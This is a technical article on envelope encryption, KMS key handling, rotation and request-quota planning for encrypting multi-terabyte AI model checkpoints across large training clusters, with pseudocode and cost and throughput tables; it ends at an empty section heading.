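# Envelope encryption and data-key caching for large model checkpoints

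## Root keys, data keys and the size of a checkpoint

Envelope encryption protects a large body of data with a small secret. A program encrypts the data with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a root key that never leaves a guarded device or service. The encrypted data key can then be kept in ordinary storage next to the data. The method suits the saved copies of large AI models because they run to hundreds of gigabytes or several terabytes, and anyone who obtains a readable copy can run the model without its developer's permission.

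Thousands of machines may open the same checkpoint at once, and each needs the data keys first. Data-key caching, which keeps data keys in memory for reuse, reduces traffic to the key service but leaves usable keys on more machines for longer.

### What a checkpoint holds

A neural network consists mostly of numbers called parameters or weights, which training adjusts step by step. A checkpoint is a saved copy of those weights, often with the optimizer state, the running figures the training algorithm needs to continue from the same point. Training jobs write checkpoints at intervals because hardware fails. In most large jobs all the processors (GPUs) work in sync, so when one GPU or server fails, every machine restarts from the last checkpoint. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes this, based on work at Meta.

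The size of a checkpoint is the number of parameters times the bytes stored for each one. In a June 2025 storage guide, AWS gives the example of a model with 100 billion parameters. In a 16-bit format, the weights take 2 bytes each, or 200 GB. The optimizer state adds about 8 bytes per parameter, or 800 GB, for a total of 1 TB.

*TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher count of 14 bytes per parameter for a full training checkpoint: 2 for the 16-bit weights, and 12 for a 32-bit master copy of the weights and the two running averages that Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps for every parameter. The 4-byte difference between the two estimates is the size of the master copy. The optimizer state can be left out if the model will only be run, but *DataStates-LLM* (2026) reports that it is needed to restart training. The paper also reports that checkpoint size grows roughly in proportion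 to the number of layers and to the square of the model's width, so a model twice as wide needs about four times the space.

| Parameters | Weights only (2 bytes each) | Training state at 10 bytes | Training state at 14 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 200 GB | 1 TB | 1.4 TB |
| 800 billion | 1.6 TB | 8 TB | 11.2 TB |
| 1.6 trillion | 3.2 TB | 16 TB | 22.4 TB |

Checkpoints as large as those in the lower rows already exist. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model of April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to NVIDIA. Only 49 billion are active at a time, but a checkpoint has to hold them all, which takes 3.2 TB at two bytes each and less in formats with fewer bits per weight. For training runs, the best survey is *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* (Lockwood, 2025), from the storage vendor VAST Data. It analysed 85,000 checkpoints from 40 production runs, each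 on more than 1,024 GPUs. Lockwood estimated the checkpoint sizes and divided them by an assumed 14 bytes per parameter, which gave models of 45 billion to over 1 trillion parameters. The estimated checkpoints therefore ranged from about 630 GB to more than 14 TB. One run, training a model of 800 billion parameters, saved a checkpoint every 40 minutes and took a median of 3.6 minutes to copy it to shared storage, or roughly 52 GB a second.

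Training jobs read far more checkpoint data than they write. In the AWS case, a cluster of 500 machines with 4,000 accelerators holds 125 identical replicas of the model. The replicas stay synchronized, so only one needs to write its 1 TB. After a restart, all 125 must load the checkpoint, and the cluster reads 125 TB. Han and colleagues explain that a checkpoint is split into many shard files because each process normally handles only its own part of the model.

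### The running example

The following arithmetic uses an invented cluster of 4,096 hosts with 8 processes each, or 32,768 processes in all. The processes work from a 512 GB checkpoint split into 128 shard files of 4 GB each, where 1 GB is a billion bytes.

These figures are typical for 2026. At 2 bytes per parameter, 512 GB holds the weights of a 256-billion-parameter model. At 14 bytes, it holds the full training state of a model with about 37 billion parameters. With one process per GPU, the cluster is about the same size as the one running a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, which Salpekar and colleagues report was interrupted 2.3 times per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, the hypothetical cluster would restart and reread its checkpoint nine or ten times a day.

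### Keys and the places that hold them

In symmetric encryption the same key turns readable data (plaintext) into unreadable data (ciphertext) and back again. The standard cipher is AES, here with a key of 256 bits, or 32 bytes. Key services commonly use it in a mode called GCM, which also produces an authentication tag, a short value that lets the holder of the key detect any change to the ciphertext. A AWS post on encryption limits writes the operation as

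(C, T) = AES-GCM(K, IV, AAD, P)

where K is the key, P the plaintext, C the ciphertext and T the tag. IV is an initialization vector, a value that must never occur twice with the same key. AAD is additional data that stays readable but that the tag also protects. One such operation can cover at most 2³² − 2 blocks of 16 bytes, or 68.72 GB. The 512 GB checkpoint therefore cannot pass through AES-GCM in one piece, though a 4 GB shard file can.

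Symmetric encryption reduces the problem of hiding a 512 GB checkpoint to hiding a 32-byte key, but the key still needs protection. Storing it in a configuration file next to the checkpoint gives no protection, because anyone who can copy the checkpoint can also copy the key.

A hardware security module (HSM) is a device built to store such keys and use them internally. A program sends it data and gets back a result, never the key. The HSMs that AWS rents out through CloudHSM delete their keys when they detect tampering and lock a user out after a fixed number of failed logins.

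A key management service (KMS) is a network service that holds keys, checks whether a caller has permission to use them, and performs the requested operation. Cloud providers run these services for many customers, usually using HSMs. The key that stays inside the service is the root key. At AWS, root keys never leave the HSMs unencrypted, so the only way to use one is to call the service. Google customers can choose between keys held in HSMs and keys protected by software. In both cases, the key material never leaves the service's boundary, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption* (updated in April 2026).

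A data key is a symmetric key, usually 32 bytes, that encrypts the checkpoint itself. To wrap a data key is to encrypt it under another key, and to unwrap it is to reverse that. The two steps of envelope encryption are then

ciphertext = Encrypt(data key, shard file)

wrapped data key = Encrypt(root key, data key)

and the writer stores both results together. A reader who has permission to use the root key sends the wrapped data key to the KMS, gets the plain data key back, and decrypts the file on its own processor. AWS KMS also accepts an encryption context, a set of non-secret labels such as the file's name, which it binds to the wrapped key. An unwrap request that does not supply exactly the same labels fails.

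One root key can serve a very large number of data keys. With random initialization vectors, a plain AES-GCM key needs replacing after 2³² encryptions, because a repeated vector becomes too likely. According to AWS's post on encryption limits, AWS KMS avoids this limit by deriving a fresh key from the root key and a random 128-bit number at every call.

Providers use different terms. Google calls the data key a "data encryption key" and the key that wraps it a "key encryption key". "Root" is also relative, because Google encrypts its customers' software-protected keys under its own master key. Some designs add an intermediate key between the root and data keys. The root key wraps the intermediate key, which can then unwrap many data keys without a call to the KMS.

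### Why the file cannot go through the key service

The KMS interface rules out sending it the whole checkpoint, though that would be simpler and would keep every key inside the KMS. Each call accepts at most 4,096 bytes of plaintext, according to AWS's *Encrypt*, the reference page for that operation. Writing the checkpoint in the running example would take 125 million calls, and each full read would take as many again.

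Raising the limit would not help much, because the hardware behind such services does many small operations but moves little data. Microsoft lists a maximum of 10,000 AES encryptions a second for its Azure Cloud HSM, at 4 KB each. That is about 40 MB a second, or perhaps three times as much when all three of the instance's partitions are available. At 40 MB a second, encrypting the 512 GB checkpoint once would take a little over three and a half hours. The storage system in Lockwood's 800-billion-parameter run would move it in about ten seconds. Other products have rates of the same order. AWS, for example, publishes 2,000 to 5,000 RSA signatures a second, also a small operation, for clusters of two to six HSMs.

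The same hardware handles key wrapping well. If every shard file has its own data key, the example needs 128 data keys of 32 bytes each, or 4,096 bytes in total, which is the most a single Encrypt call could carry. Microsoft measured about 2,100 wraps and 2,200 unwraps a second with 256-bit AES keys on one partition of Managed HSM, another of its products. These are best-case numbers, but at anything near them 128 unwraps take less than a tenth of a second. For large data, Microsoft recommends keeping only the key encryption key in the HSM and using it to wrap the keys below it. The number of calls rises again when 32,768 processes each request their own keys, and providers set request quotas that limit how many calls a customer may make each second.

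Wrapping also means that changing the root key takes little computation. The operator unwraps the 128 data keys, wraps them under the new root key and leaves the 512 GB of ciphertext unchanged.

### What the envelope protects, and what it leaves open

A thief who takes a disk, copies a storage bucket or finds an old backup gets 128 files of ciphertext and 128 wrapped data keys. The wrapped keys are useless without the root key, so AWS considers it safe to store them beside the data. To unwrap them, the thief would have to call the KMS with credentials that allow it.

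An overly broad storage permission is a more ordinary danger. Someone might give a contractor's account or a reporting job read access to every bucket in the organization, including the one that holds the checkpoints. With envelope encryption, that access is not enough to read the weights, because doing so also requires permission to use the root key. This protection holds only while different people control the two permissions. Google Cloud advises separating the people who administer keys from those who administer data, and lets customers keep keys in a different project from the data they protect. The encryption that Google applies by default to everything it stores protects against disk theft but not against an account with too much access, because Google manages those keys itself and the customer cannot withhold them from anyone.

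Envelope encryption does not stop someone with delete permission from deleting a checkpoint, although the authentication tag will reveal an alteration. Losing a root key also makes every checkpoint that depends on it unreadable. AWS cannot recover a CloudHSM customer's keys if the customer loses the credentials, and a cluster with only one HSM can lose any key created since the last daily backup.

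The largest gap is a compromised host that has permission to decrypt. A training host needs the plaintext weights in memory to compute with them, and it needs the plaintext data key to decrypt them. The data key leaves the KMS by design. AWS describes data keys as a way for a remote system to encrypt and decrypt locally, without sending the sensitive data to the service. An attacker who controls such a host can copy the weights from memory. The attacker can also use the host's credentials to get more keys from the KMS, because the attacker's requests carry the same identity as the training job's.

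A stolen data key is worse than a stolen password in that it works anywhere, against any copy of the ciphertext, with no further call to the KMS. Disabling the root key stops new unwraps but does not remove data keys from hosts that already hold them, and rewrapping the same data key under a new root key does not stop an attacker who has it in plaintext. The owner would have to re-encrypt the files with new data keys, and even that does not protect ciphertext the attacker has already copied. In the running example, up to 4,096 hosts could leak a data key, although none of them ever holds the root key.

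## Writing and opening an encrypted checkpoint, step by step

The running example has 128 shard files of 4 GB each, and each file gets its own data key. Using each key for only one encryption avoids repeated initialization vectors, and someone who steals a key can decrypt only 4 GB of the 512 GB checkpoint. A file above AES-GCM's size limit must be encrypted in pieces. The AWS Encryption SDK, a library that encrypts data on the customer's own machines, does this by default.

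The steps below use AWS KMS operation names. Other services follow the same order with small differences. With Google Cloud KMS, for example, the caller generates the data key and sends it to the service for wrapping.

### Writing a checkpoint

```
for each shard file f:
    context = {run: "r17", step: "42000", shard: f.number}
    key, wrapped = KMS.GenerateDataKey(root_key_id, "AES_256", context)
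    iv = 12 random bytes
    ciphertext, tag = AES_GCM_encrypt(key, iv, context, f.contents)
    storage.write(f.name, iv + ciphertext + tag)
    manifest.add(f.name, wrapped, context)
    erase(key)
storage.write("manifest", manifest)
```

GenerateDataKey is the only call to the KMS. It returns two copies of a new data key, one in plaintext and one wrapped under the root key. The key's bytes are random and unrelated to the caller or the root key, according to AWS's *GenerateDataKey* reference page. The KMS keeps neither copy, so if the writer loses the wrapped one, the file can't be decrypted.

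The KMS cannot encrypt data with a data key, so the writer does that itself with a library such as OpenSSL. AES-GCM produces ciphertext of the same length as the plaintext, plus a 16-byte tag. If the whole file is encrypted in one operation, a single tag covers it, and a reader has to process all 4 GB before it can trust any of it. The Encryption SDK instead cuts the data into frames of 4 KB by default, each with its own tag and with the frame's number as its initialization vector. A 4 GB file then has nearly a million tags, which take up about 16 MB. A custom format could use frames of a few megabytes, with far fewer tags.

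The writer stores the wrapped key and the labels in a manifest, a small file that lists the shard files. The wrapped key in AWS's sample response is 167 bytes, so 128 wrapped keys of that size take about 21 KB. Losing the manifest makes the whole checkpoint unreadable, so the operator should keep copies. The writer saves the manifest last, so a job that crashes halfway doesn't leave a manifest that lists missing files.

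The plaintext key is hard to erase completely. AWS advises erasing it as soon as possible, but a reply over HTTP contains the key as Base64 text, so the program has to erase that copy too. Some languages, such as Python, can leave copies in memory that the program cannot reliably overwrite.

Two variants of the call keep the plaintext key away from machines that do not need it. GenerateDataKeyWithoutPlaintext returns only the wrapped copy, so a coordinating server could prepare all 128 keys without receiving any of them in plaintext, and each writer would then unwrap its own. AWS also lets a caller attach a signed document from a Nitro Enclave, an isolated environment on the host. The KMS then encrypts the data key to the enclave's public key instead of returning it in plaintext. This hides the data key from the rest of the host, but it does not hide the weights if the training process runs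 outside the enclave.

### Choosing the encryption context

The labels in `context` are the encryption context, which an unwrap request must match exactly, including case. They are optional, but AWS strongly recommends them. Their main use is to verify the integrity and authenticity of the data, according to AWS's *Encryption context*.

An attacker who can write to the storage bucket but has no permission to use the root key cannot read or forge a shard file. The attacker could still copy shard 18 and its manifest entry over those of shard 17. Without labels, every tag would still verify and the job would load the wrong weights. Labels prevent this because the KMS rejects the reader's request for shard 17's key when the wrapped key belongs to shard 18. The `step` label likewise stops an attacker from substituting an older checkpoint.

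This works only if the reader determines the expected labels independently of the manifest, because the attacker can swap the manifest's labels too. When the Encryption SDK decrypts a file, it takes the encryption context from the file's header, and AWS tells applications to check that context before they use the plaintext.

AWS suggests using part of the file's path as a label, which makes decryption fail if someone renames or moves the file. This can be a nuisance for checkpoints, because operators routinely move them between buckets. A label made from the run, step and shard number avoids the problem, because these stay the same after a move.

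Labels can also narrow permissions. A key policy, the list of rules attached to a root key, can let a role unwrap data keys only when the request includes a particular label. One root key could then serve several training runs while an evaluation team's role can open only run `r17`. But the labels appear in plaintext in the audit log, so they should not include the name of an unannounced model.

### Opening a checkpoint

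```
for each shard file f that this process needs:
    expected = {run: "r17", step: "42000", shard: f.number}
    entry = manifest[f.name]
    key = KMS.Decrypt(entry.wrapped, expected, root_key_id)
    iv, ciphertext, tag = storage.read(f.name)
    contents = AES_GCM_decrypt(key, iv, expected, ciphertext, tag)
    erase(key)
```

The KMS checks that the reader has permission to use the root key and that the labels match. If either check fails, it returns an error and no key. If both succeed, it returns the plaintext data key, and the rest of the work happens on the host. `AES_GCM_decrypt` stops with an error if the tag is wrong.

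The caller could omit `root_key_id`, because AWS KMS records the root key's identity inside the wrapped key, but AWS advises including it. Otherwise, an attacker with write access to storage could plant a file whose data key is wrapped under a root key they control. The file would open without an error if the job's permissions covered that key.

A valid tag shows that nobody without the data key has changed the file, but not which key holder wrote it, because the same symmetric key encrypts and decrypts. An inference server that can decrypt shard 17 and write to storage could replace the shard with altered weights and a valid tag. For this reason, AWS recommends digital signatures when one group of users encrypts and another decrypts, as when a training team hands a model to a serving team, and the Encryption SDK signs by default.

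AES-GCM also has a rarer weakness: an attacker can sometimes construct a ciphertext that decrypts to different readable contents under two different keys. AWS's *Amazon S3 Encryption Client concepts* describes a defence called key commitment, in which the writer stores a non-secret identifier that matches only one data key, and the reader checks it before accepting the file. Current versions of AWS's client-side libraries do this by default, which adds 30 to 56 bytes to each file.

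Readers that use the Encryption SDK should also limit how many wrapped keys they try for one file. The format allows up to 65,535 wrapped keys, so a malicious file could make a host send enough requests to exhaust the customer's quota.

### What the audit log records

CloudTrail, AWS's logging service, records calls to the KMS. The sample entries on the *GenerateDataKey* and *Decrypt* pages of AWS's KMS guide include the caller's identity, the time, the source address, the root key, the encryption context and an identifier for the version of the root key. The GenerateDataKey entry also includes the data key's type. Neither entry contains the data key, and the Decrypt entry also omits the wrapped key.

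Writing the example checkpoint therefore leaves 128 GenerateDataKey log entries, each labelled with a run, step and shard. Every Decrypt call adds another entry, and failed calls also record an error code, such as IncorrectKeyException when the caller named the wrong root key. Several failures from an account that has never opened a checkpoint could reasonably trigger an alert.

An entry in the KMS log shows that a host obtained the key to shard 17 at a certain time, but not what happened to the key afterwards. The host may have decrypted the file once, kept the key for a week or sent it elsewhere. Storage access logs fill part of this gap, but they do not cover copies of the ciphertext outside that storage service.

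### Server-side and client-side encryption

The procedures above use client-side encryption, in which the training host encrypts and decrypts the checkpoint. In server-side encryption, the storage service does this instead. AWS describes how its storage service, Amazon S3, does it. On upload, S3 gets a data key from the KMS, encrypts the file, removes the plaintext key from memory and stores the wrapped key with the file. On download, S3 sends the wrapped key to the KMS to be unwrapped, decrypts the file and returns the plaintext to the caller over an encrypted connection.

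With server-side encryption, the training job needs no encryption code, but it needs permission to use the root key as well as to read or write the file. An ordinary upload requires permission to generate data keys, and a download requires permission to unwrap them. A multipart upload, the usual method for files of several gigabytes, requires both. This makes it harder to set up hosts that can write checkpoints but not open old ones, because only storage permissions would keep them from reading those files. With client-side encryption, a write-only host needs just the GenerateDataKey permission from the KMS.

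| | Server-side | Client-side |
|---|---|---|
| Where the plaintext data key exists | In the storage service, briefly | On the training host |
| What the storage service receives | Plaintext | Ciphertext |
| Stolen disk or backup | Protected | Protected |
| Account with storage permission but no key permission | Protected | Protected |
| Attacker inside the storage service | Exposed | Protected |
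| Downloaded copies on local disks and file caches | Plaintext, unless something else encrypts them | Ciphertext until a host decrypts them |
| Attacker on a training host | Can download files that the host may read | Can download the same files and take reusable data keys |

The last row gives the main argument for server-side encryption. Data keys never reach the training hosts, so an attacker who takes over a host can copy only the data they download before the owner revokes the host's credentials. With client-side encryption, the attacker can also steal data keys, which still work after the credentials are revoked.

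Client-side encryption is the better choice when the storage provider is part of the threat, or when files pass through caches and other machines on their way to the GPUs. It adds less if the same company provides both the storage and the GPUs, because that company's machines handle the plaintext weights during training anyway. Client-side and server-side encryption can also be used together. Since January 2023, S3 has encrypted every new file under its own keys unless the customer chooses another method, so a file that a host has already encrypted gets a second layer.

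That default layer does not give the customer control of a root key. To separate key permissions from storage permissions, the customer has to select KMS encryption and should specify a key that it manages. If an upload specifies KMS encryption but no key, S3 uses one that AWS manages, and the customer cannot share files encrypted under that key with another AWS account. A bucket policy can block uploads that do not specify a KMS key.

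S3 can also encrypt files with a key that the customer supplies. This avoids the KMS, but the customer must store and protect the keys. AWS's *Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice* (2026) announced that, from April, S3 would disable this option by default on all new general-purpose buckets and refuse new writes that use it on existing buckets in accounts with no files encrypted this way, so a new checkpoint store should not depend on it.

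### Rotating the root key

Rotating a root key replaces its secret bytes, which AWS calls key material. AWS's *Rotate Amazon KMS keys* describes rotation for material that the KMS generated itself. With automatic rotation on, the KMS creates new material every 365 days by default, and the customer can also rotate on demand. The root key keeps the same identifier, and the KMS keeps every old version of the material until the customer deletes the whole key. The KMS wraps data keys with the newest version. To unwrap a data key, it finds the version used to wrap it.

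In the running example, the pseudocode stays the same after a key rotation. Last month's checkpoint still opens under the old key version, and tonight's uses the new one. The old checkpoint's 128 data keys and its ciphertext don't change.

This kind of rotation does little for security. A root key that only wraps data keys gets so little use that AWS considers the risk of overuse very low, and AWS says the usual reasons to rotate are business rules, contracts and government regulations. The old key versions still work, so a caller with permission to unwrap can still open old checkpoints.

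### Re-wrapping data keys under a new root key

An operator who wants to retire a root key entirely has to create a new one and move the data keys to it. Inside the KMS, AWS's ReEncrypt operation unwraps a data key, wraps it under the new root key and returns the result, so the plaintext key never reaches the operator's machine.

```
for each entry in manifest:
    entry.wrapped = KMS.ReEncrypt(entry.wrapped, entry.context,
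                                  old_root_key_id, new_root_key_id)
storage.write("manifest.new", manifest)
```

For the example checkpoint, this takes 128 calls and a new 21 KB manifest, and the ciphertext does not change. According to AWS's *re_encrypt*, the caller needs permission to re-encrypt on both root keys, which can be in different AWS accounts. The operation can also change the encryption context, but that would not work with the format above, because each file's tag covers the same labels and would no longer match.

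AWS's *Rotate keys manually* warns that the old root key has to stay enabled until every data key has moved to the new root key. Any Decrypt entry in the audit log that names the old root key points to a file that still depends on it. A checkpoint that nobody has opened leaves no such entry, so the operator also needs to search the manifests. Disabling the old key first and deleting it much later is safer, because the operator can re-enable a disabled key.

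Re-wrapping is easy in this design because the wrapped keys are in a separate file. Other formats make it harder:

- The S3 Encryption Client, AWS's library for client-side encryption of S3 files, puts the wrapped key in the file's metadata by default. S3 metadata cannot change without replacing the file. The client can instead store the wrapped key in a separate instruction file, which an AWS post recommends because it allows re-wrapping without touching the encrypted file. The Java client has a request for re-wrapping this way, but it is for AES and RSA wrapping keys that the customer holds, not for keys in the KMS.
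- The Encryption SDK puts the wrapped keys in the header of the encrypted file, and the header has its own authentication field. Replacing a wrapped key means recomputing at least that field, which requires the plaintext data key.

ReEncrypt does not accept whole files from either library, because their formats are incompatible with the KMS.

For server-side encryption, S3 can now re-wrap a file's data key under a new root key without moving the file. AWS's *Change the server-side encryption type of Amazon S3 objects* announced this operation, UpdateObjectEncryption, in January 2026. It typically takes milliseconds whatever the file's size, according to AWS's *Updating server-side encryption for existing data*, and a batch job can apply it to a whole bucket.

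The operation changes only the current version of a file unless the request names an older one, and it does not update replicas in other buckets. An operator retiring a root key can therefore leave data keys under it without noticing. The operation also fails on files under S3 Object Lock, which prevents changes for a set period. In the strictest mode, the customer has to keep the old root key until that period ends.

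### When a data key has leaked

Rotating the key-encryption key or re-wrapping the data key does not help once an attacker has the plaintext data key, because neither changes the data key or the ciphertext it decrypts.

The owner is better off if the attacker copied the ciphertext and the manifest but has not yet unwrapped any keys. If the owner re-wraps the data keys under a new root key and then disables the old one, the stolen manifest becomes useless, even if the attacker later obtains credentials for the new root key's account. Ordinary rotation would not do this, because the old version would still unwrap the stolen entries for anyone with permission. The audit log can help tell the two cases apart, since it shows whether a suspected account ever called Decrypt on the checkpoint's keys. If the attacker took over a training host, the absence of such calls is only weak evidence that the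 keys are safe, because the host may already have had them in memory.

After a key leaks, the owner must re-encrypt the file and delete the old ciphertext, including earlier versions and replicas. With one key per file, a single leaked key means rewriting 4 GB. If an attacker controlled a host with all 128 keys, the owner must rewrite all 512 GB.

Each new checkpoint gets a fresh set of data keys, so the keys to an old checkpoint do not open the next one. Theft of the old keys can still be serious, because late in training the weights change little between checkpoints, and a thief who can open yesterday's checkpoint has most of what is in today's.

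## Counting key requests when thousands of nodes read at once

When a training job restarts, all its processes need their data keys at about the same moment, and the KMS's request quota makes some of them wait. The shortest possible wait for the last of them is

time to clear the burst = requests / quota

If 30,000 requests arrive together and the quota is 10,000 a second, the burst takes at least three seconds. It takes longer if nodes retry refused requests too late to use each second's full quota, or if other programs share the quota. If other programs use 3,000 requests a second, the job has only 7,000 left, and the minimum rises to about 4.3 seconds.

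The number of requests is a product too:

requests = readers × files each reader opens × key requests per file

The three read patterns below all use the running example's 32,768 processes on 4,096 hosts and its 128 shard files, but the highest request count is 8,000 times the lowest. All the counts are calculated, not measured on a working cluster.

### Pattern A: each process opens one file

Each process reads the one shard file that holds its part of the model, so the cluster makes 32,768 requests to the KMS. The whole model spans 128 processes, or 16 hosts, so the cluster holds 256 identical copies and the KMS unwraps each of the 128 data keys 256 times.

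At 10,000 requests a second, this burst clears in 3.3 seconds. A cluster that always reads this way hardly needs a cache.

### Pattern B: each process opens all 128 files

If each of the 32,768 processes requests all 128 keys, the cluster makes 32,768 × 128 = 4,194,304 requests. This can happen when the operator divides the model among GPUs differently from the job that wrote the checkpoint, so that each process needs a slice of every file. Each process still reads 4 GB in total, about 31 MB from each file, but it now needs 128 keys instead of one. A badly written loader can cause the same number of requests by opening every file just to find out which weights are in it.

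A process can read a 31 MB slice by itself only if the writer encrypted the file in frames. If the whole file has a single authentication tag, each process has to read all 512 GB to verify it.

File layout affects the number of key requests even without a cache. AWS re:Post's *Lowering S3 KMS Decrypt API Costs in Amazon EMR Spark Jobs* recommends combining small files into fewer large ones for data-processing jobs, because each file read causes an unwrap. For the same reason, the 128 checkpoint files in the example are better than, say, 1,024 files of 500 MB, which would raise pattern B to 33.6 million requests.

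The writer could also wrap all 128 data keys together, since they just fit in one AWS KMS Encrypt call. Each process would then get every key with one request, reducing pattern B to 32,768 requests. However, a process that needs only one file would receive the keys to all the files, and the encryption context could no longer tie a key to a particular shard.

### Pattern C: each host reads the checkpoint in small ranges

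Suppose each host copies the whole checkpoint to its local disk, and the storage service handles the encryption. Programs usually download a 4 GB file in multiple requests. AWS's *Performance design patterns for Amazon S3* recommends fetching several byte ranges of a large file at once to make full use of the network connection, and AWS's Transfer Manager does this automatically. For S3-compatible storage, OVHcloud's *Object Storage* gives 8 MB and 16 MB as typical range sizes.

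At 8 MB per request, each file takes 500 requests and the checkpoint takes 64,000. Together, 4,096 hosts send 262,144,000 requests to the storage service. If the service sends an unwrap request to the KMS for each one, the KMS receives the same number.

AWS's documentation supports this count but does not fully confirm it. According to AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys*, S3 calls KMS for every request against a file encrypted under a KMS key, unless the customer has turned on bucket-level keys. A ranged read is such a request, but the page does not mention ranged reads. Other AWS material counts calls by file. An example on the AWS Architecture Blog counts 2,560 KMS calls for an account that downloads 1,811 files and uploads 749.

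The 262 million figure is therefore an inference from AWS's general statement. If S3 unwrapped a key only once for each file a host downloads, the count would fall to 4,096 × 128 = 524,288. An operator can test this by downloading one encrypted file in a known number of ranges and counting the Decrypt entries in the audit log.

Larger ranges reduce the number in proportion, so 64 MB ranges would bring it to about 33 million. For files uploaded in parts, AWS recommends reading with the same part sizes, so the writer's choice of part size also affects the KMS load when others read the file.

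Client-side encryption avoids the problem if the host unwraps each file's key once and uses it for every range, but not if the library unwraps the key again for each range. Azure's storage services should not produce pattern C either, because, according to Microsoft, Azure services that use customer-managed keys cache the unwrapped keys and make only a few calls an hour.

### What the providers allow

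The table gives default rates for the relevant operations, as of September 2026 for AWS and June 2026 for Google. Providers change these rates, so an operator should check the current values before relying on the table.

| Service and type of root key | Requests per second | What happens above that rate |
|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS, symmetric key, most regions | 10,000 | Refused; AWS can raise the quota |
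| AWS KMS, symmetric key, in Ohio, Singapore, Sydney, Tokyo, Frankfurt and London | 20,000 | Refused; AWS can raise the quota |
| AWS KMS, symmetric key, in N. Virginia, Oregon and Ireland | 100,000 | Refused; AWS can raise the quota |
| AWS KMS, key in a CloudHSM key store | 1,800 per store | Refused; AWS does not raise the quota |
| Google Cloud KMS, software key | 1,000 | Served if there is spare capacity |
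| Google Cloud KMS, symmetric HSM key | 500 | Served if there is spare capacity |
| Google Cloud KMS, external key | 100 | Refused |
| Azure Managed HSM, one partition | About 2,200 AES-256 unwraps | No quota; the hardware sets the limit |
| Azure Cloud HSM, one partition | 10,000 AES unwraps | No separate quota listed; the hardware sets the limit |

The AWS figures come from the table in AWS's *Request quotas*. Some examples on the same page still use older, lower quotas, such as 5,500 requests a second.

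A CloudHSM key store keeps the root key in HSMs that the customer rents, rather than in HSMs that AWS shares among its customers. Its fixed quota of 1,800 requests per second makes it the slowest AWS option in the table. Its requests also count against the regional quota, and AWS may throttle it below 1,800 if the same HSMs are busy with other work. An external key store, which uses a key manager outside AWS, also starts at 1,800.

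Since 16 February 2026, Google Cloud's *Quotas* has expressed the limits in tokens, which reflect how much processing an operation needs. One symmetric operation with an HSM key uses 100 tokens, and the default allowance is 3,000,000 tokens a minute, so a project gets 30,000 operations a minute, or 500 a second on average. Because Google counts by the minute, a short burst can exceed 500 a second. Pattern A's 32,768 requests are slightly more than one minute's allowance.

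Google also serves most requests above the limit when its system has capacity, a policy it calls soft enforcement. That helps a job that occasionally exceeds the limit, but an operator cannot count on spare capacity during a restart. External keys, which stay in a key manager outside Google Cloud, have hard limits counted per second.

For projects that existed before the change, Google bases the initial limits on earlier limits and usage, so these limits can differ from the defaults. Google can also adjust a project's limits automatically. For a new project that expects heavy use, it recommends either increasing traffic gradually over one to two weeks or requesting the limits in advance. Requesting them in advance is the better option for a training cluster that goes from no traffic to full load in a second.

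Unwrapping is also much slower with an RSA root key, which has separate public and private halves, than with a symmetric one. AWS allows 1,000 operations a second on RSA keys in every region. On Google's HSMs, each decryption with a 2,048-bit RSA key uses 1,500 tokens, so the limit is about 33 a second.

Microsoft does not throttle cryptographic operations on Managed HSM, so the table shows the speed it measured on one of an instance's three partitions. Microsoft considers it safe to plan on two partitions, because maintenance and repairs sometimes take one away, and advises planning on one for a guaranteed rate. The benchmark used the same key for every request, and Microsoft warns that using many keys lowers the total rate.

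Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's general store for secrets and keys, is a poor fit for serving thousands of nodes at once. Microsoft explains in *Azure Key Vault throttling guidance* that it designed the service for fetching secrets at deployment and that the service's limits do not suit high-throughput use. One class of HSM operation is limited to 5,000 every ten seconds per subscription and 1,000 per vault.

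### Whose quota a request uses

On AWS, all requests that use symmetric keys in the same account and region share one quota, including those that S3 and other AWS services make on the customer's behalf. Creating more root keys does not increase the quota. Moving some readers to another account gives them a separate quota, because AWS counts each request against the account that makes it, even when a different account owns the key. A training team and an inference team in separate accounts can therefore share a root key without competing for requests, unless the key is in a custom key store, where all callers share the store's limit of 1,800 requests per second.

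Google, by contrast, now counts every request against the project that contains the key, so moving the readers to a second project doesn't help. The keys would have to be in different projects.

The choice of region can matter as much as any of this. S3 requires the root key to be in the same region as the bucket, so a checkpoint store in Oregon starts with ten times the quota of one in Paris, which has the default quota of 10,000.

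Management operations have their own limits. For example, AWS allows 2,000 requests a second for DescribeKey, which returns information about a root key. If every process in pattern A called DescribeKey before unwrapping, those calls would take 16 seconds and the unwraps 3.3 seconds.

### Clearing times

The next table divides the three request counts by the rates above.

| Requests accepted per second | Pattern A: 32,768 requests | Pattern B: 4,194,304 requests | Pattern C: about 262 million requests |
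|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.3 seconds | 42 seconds | 44 minutes |
| 20,000 | 1.6 seconds | 3.5 minutes | 3.6 hours |
| 10,000 | 3.3 seconds | 7.0 minutes | 7.3 hours |
| 2,200 | 15 seconds | 32 minutes | 33 hours |
| 1,800 | 18 seconds | 39 minutes | 40 hours |
| 1,000 | 33 seconds | 70 minutes | 3 days |
| 500 | 66 seconds | 2.3 hours | 6 days |
| 100 | 5.5 minutes | 12 hours | 30 days |

The pattern C column applies to any storage service that calls the KMS on every request. Among the services above, the documentation supports that assumption only for S3, so the AWS rates are the relevant ones.

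The example cluster restarts nine or ten times a day, and these delays repeat each time. If each restart read the checkpoint in pattern B, the cluster would wait for keys for a little over an hour a day at a quota of 10,000 requests a second, about six hours at 1,800, and nearly 22 hours at 500.

A daily average understates the peak load because the cluster makes all its requests in a few bursts, and its GPUs are idle during each one. Pattern B at that restart rate comes to about 39.5 million requests a day, or 457 a second, which is below every rate in the table except the 100 for external keys.

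Mencarelli's *Reducing KMS Costs with S3 Bucket Encryption* describes the same effect at a company outside AI, which made about 500 million KMS requests a day, or 5,800 a second on average. The company still hit its quota, then 50,000 a second, because an analytics tool reloaded its data from encrypted storage every hour on the hour. The team got back under the quota by spreading out the reloads.

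That traffic cost $1,500 a day at $0.03 per 10,000 requests. At the same price, one load of the example checkpoint costs about 10 cents in pattern A, $13 in pattern B and $786 in pattern C.

### Latency and parallel requests

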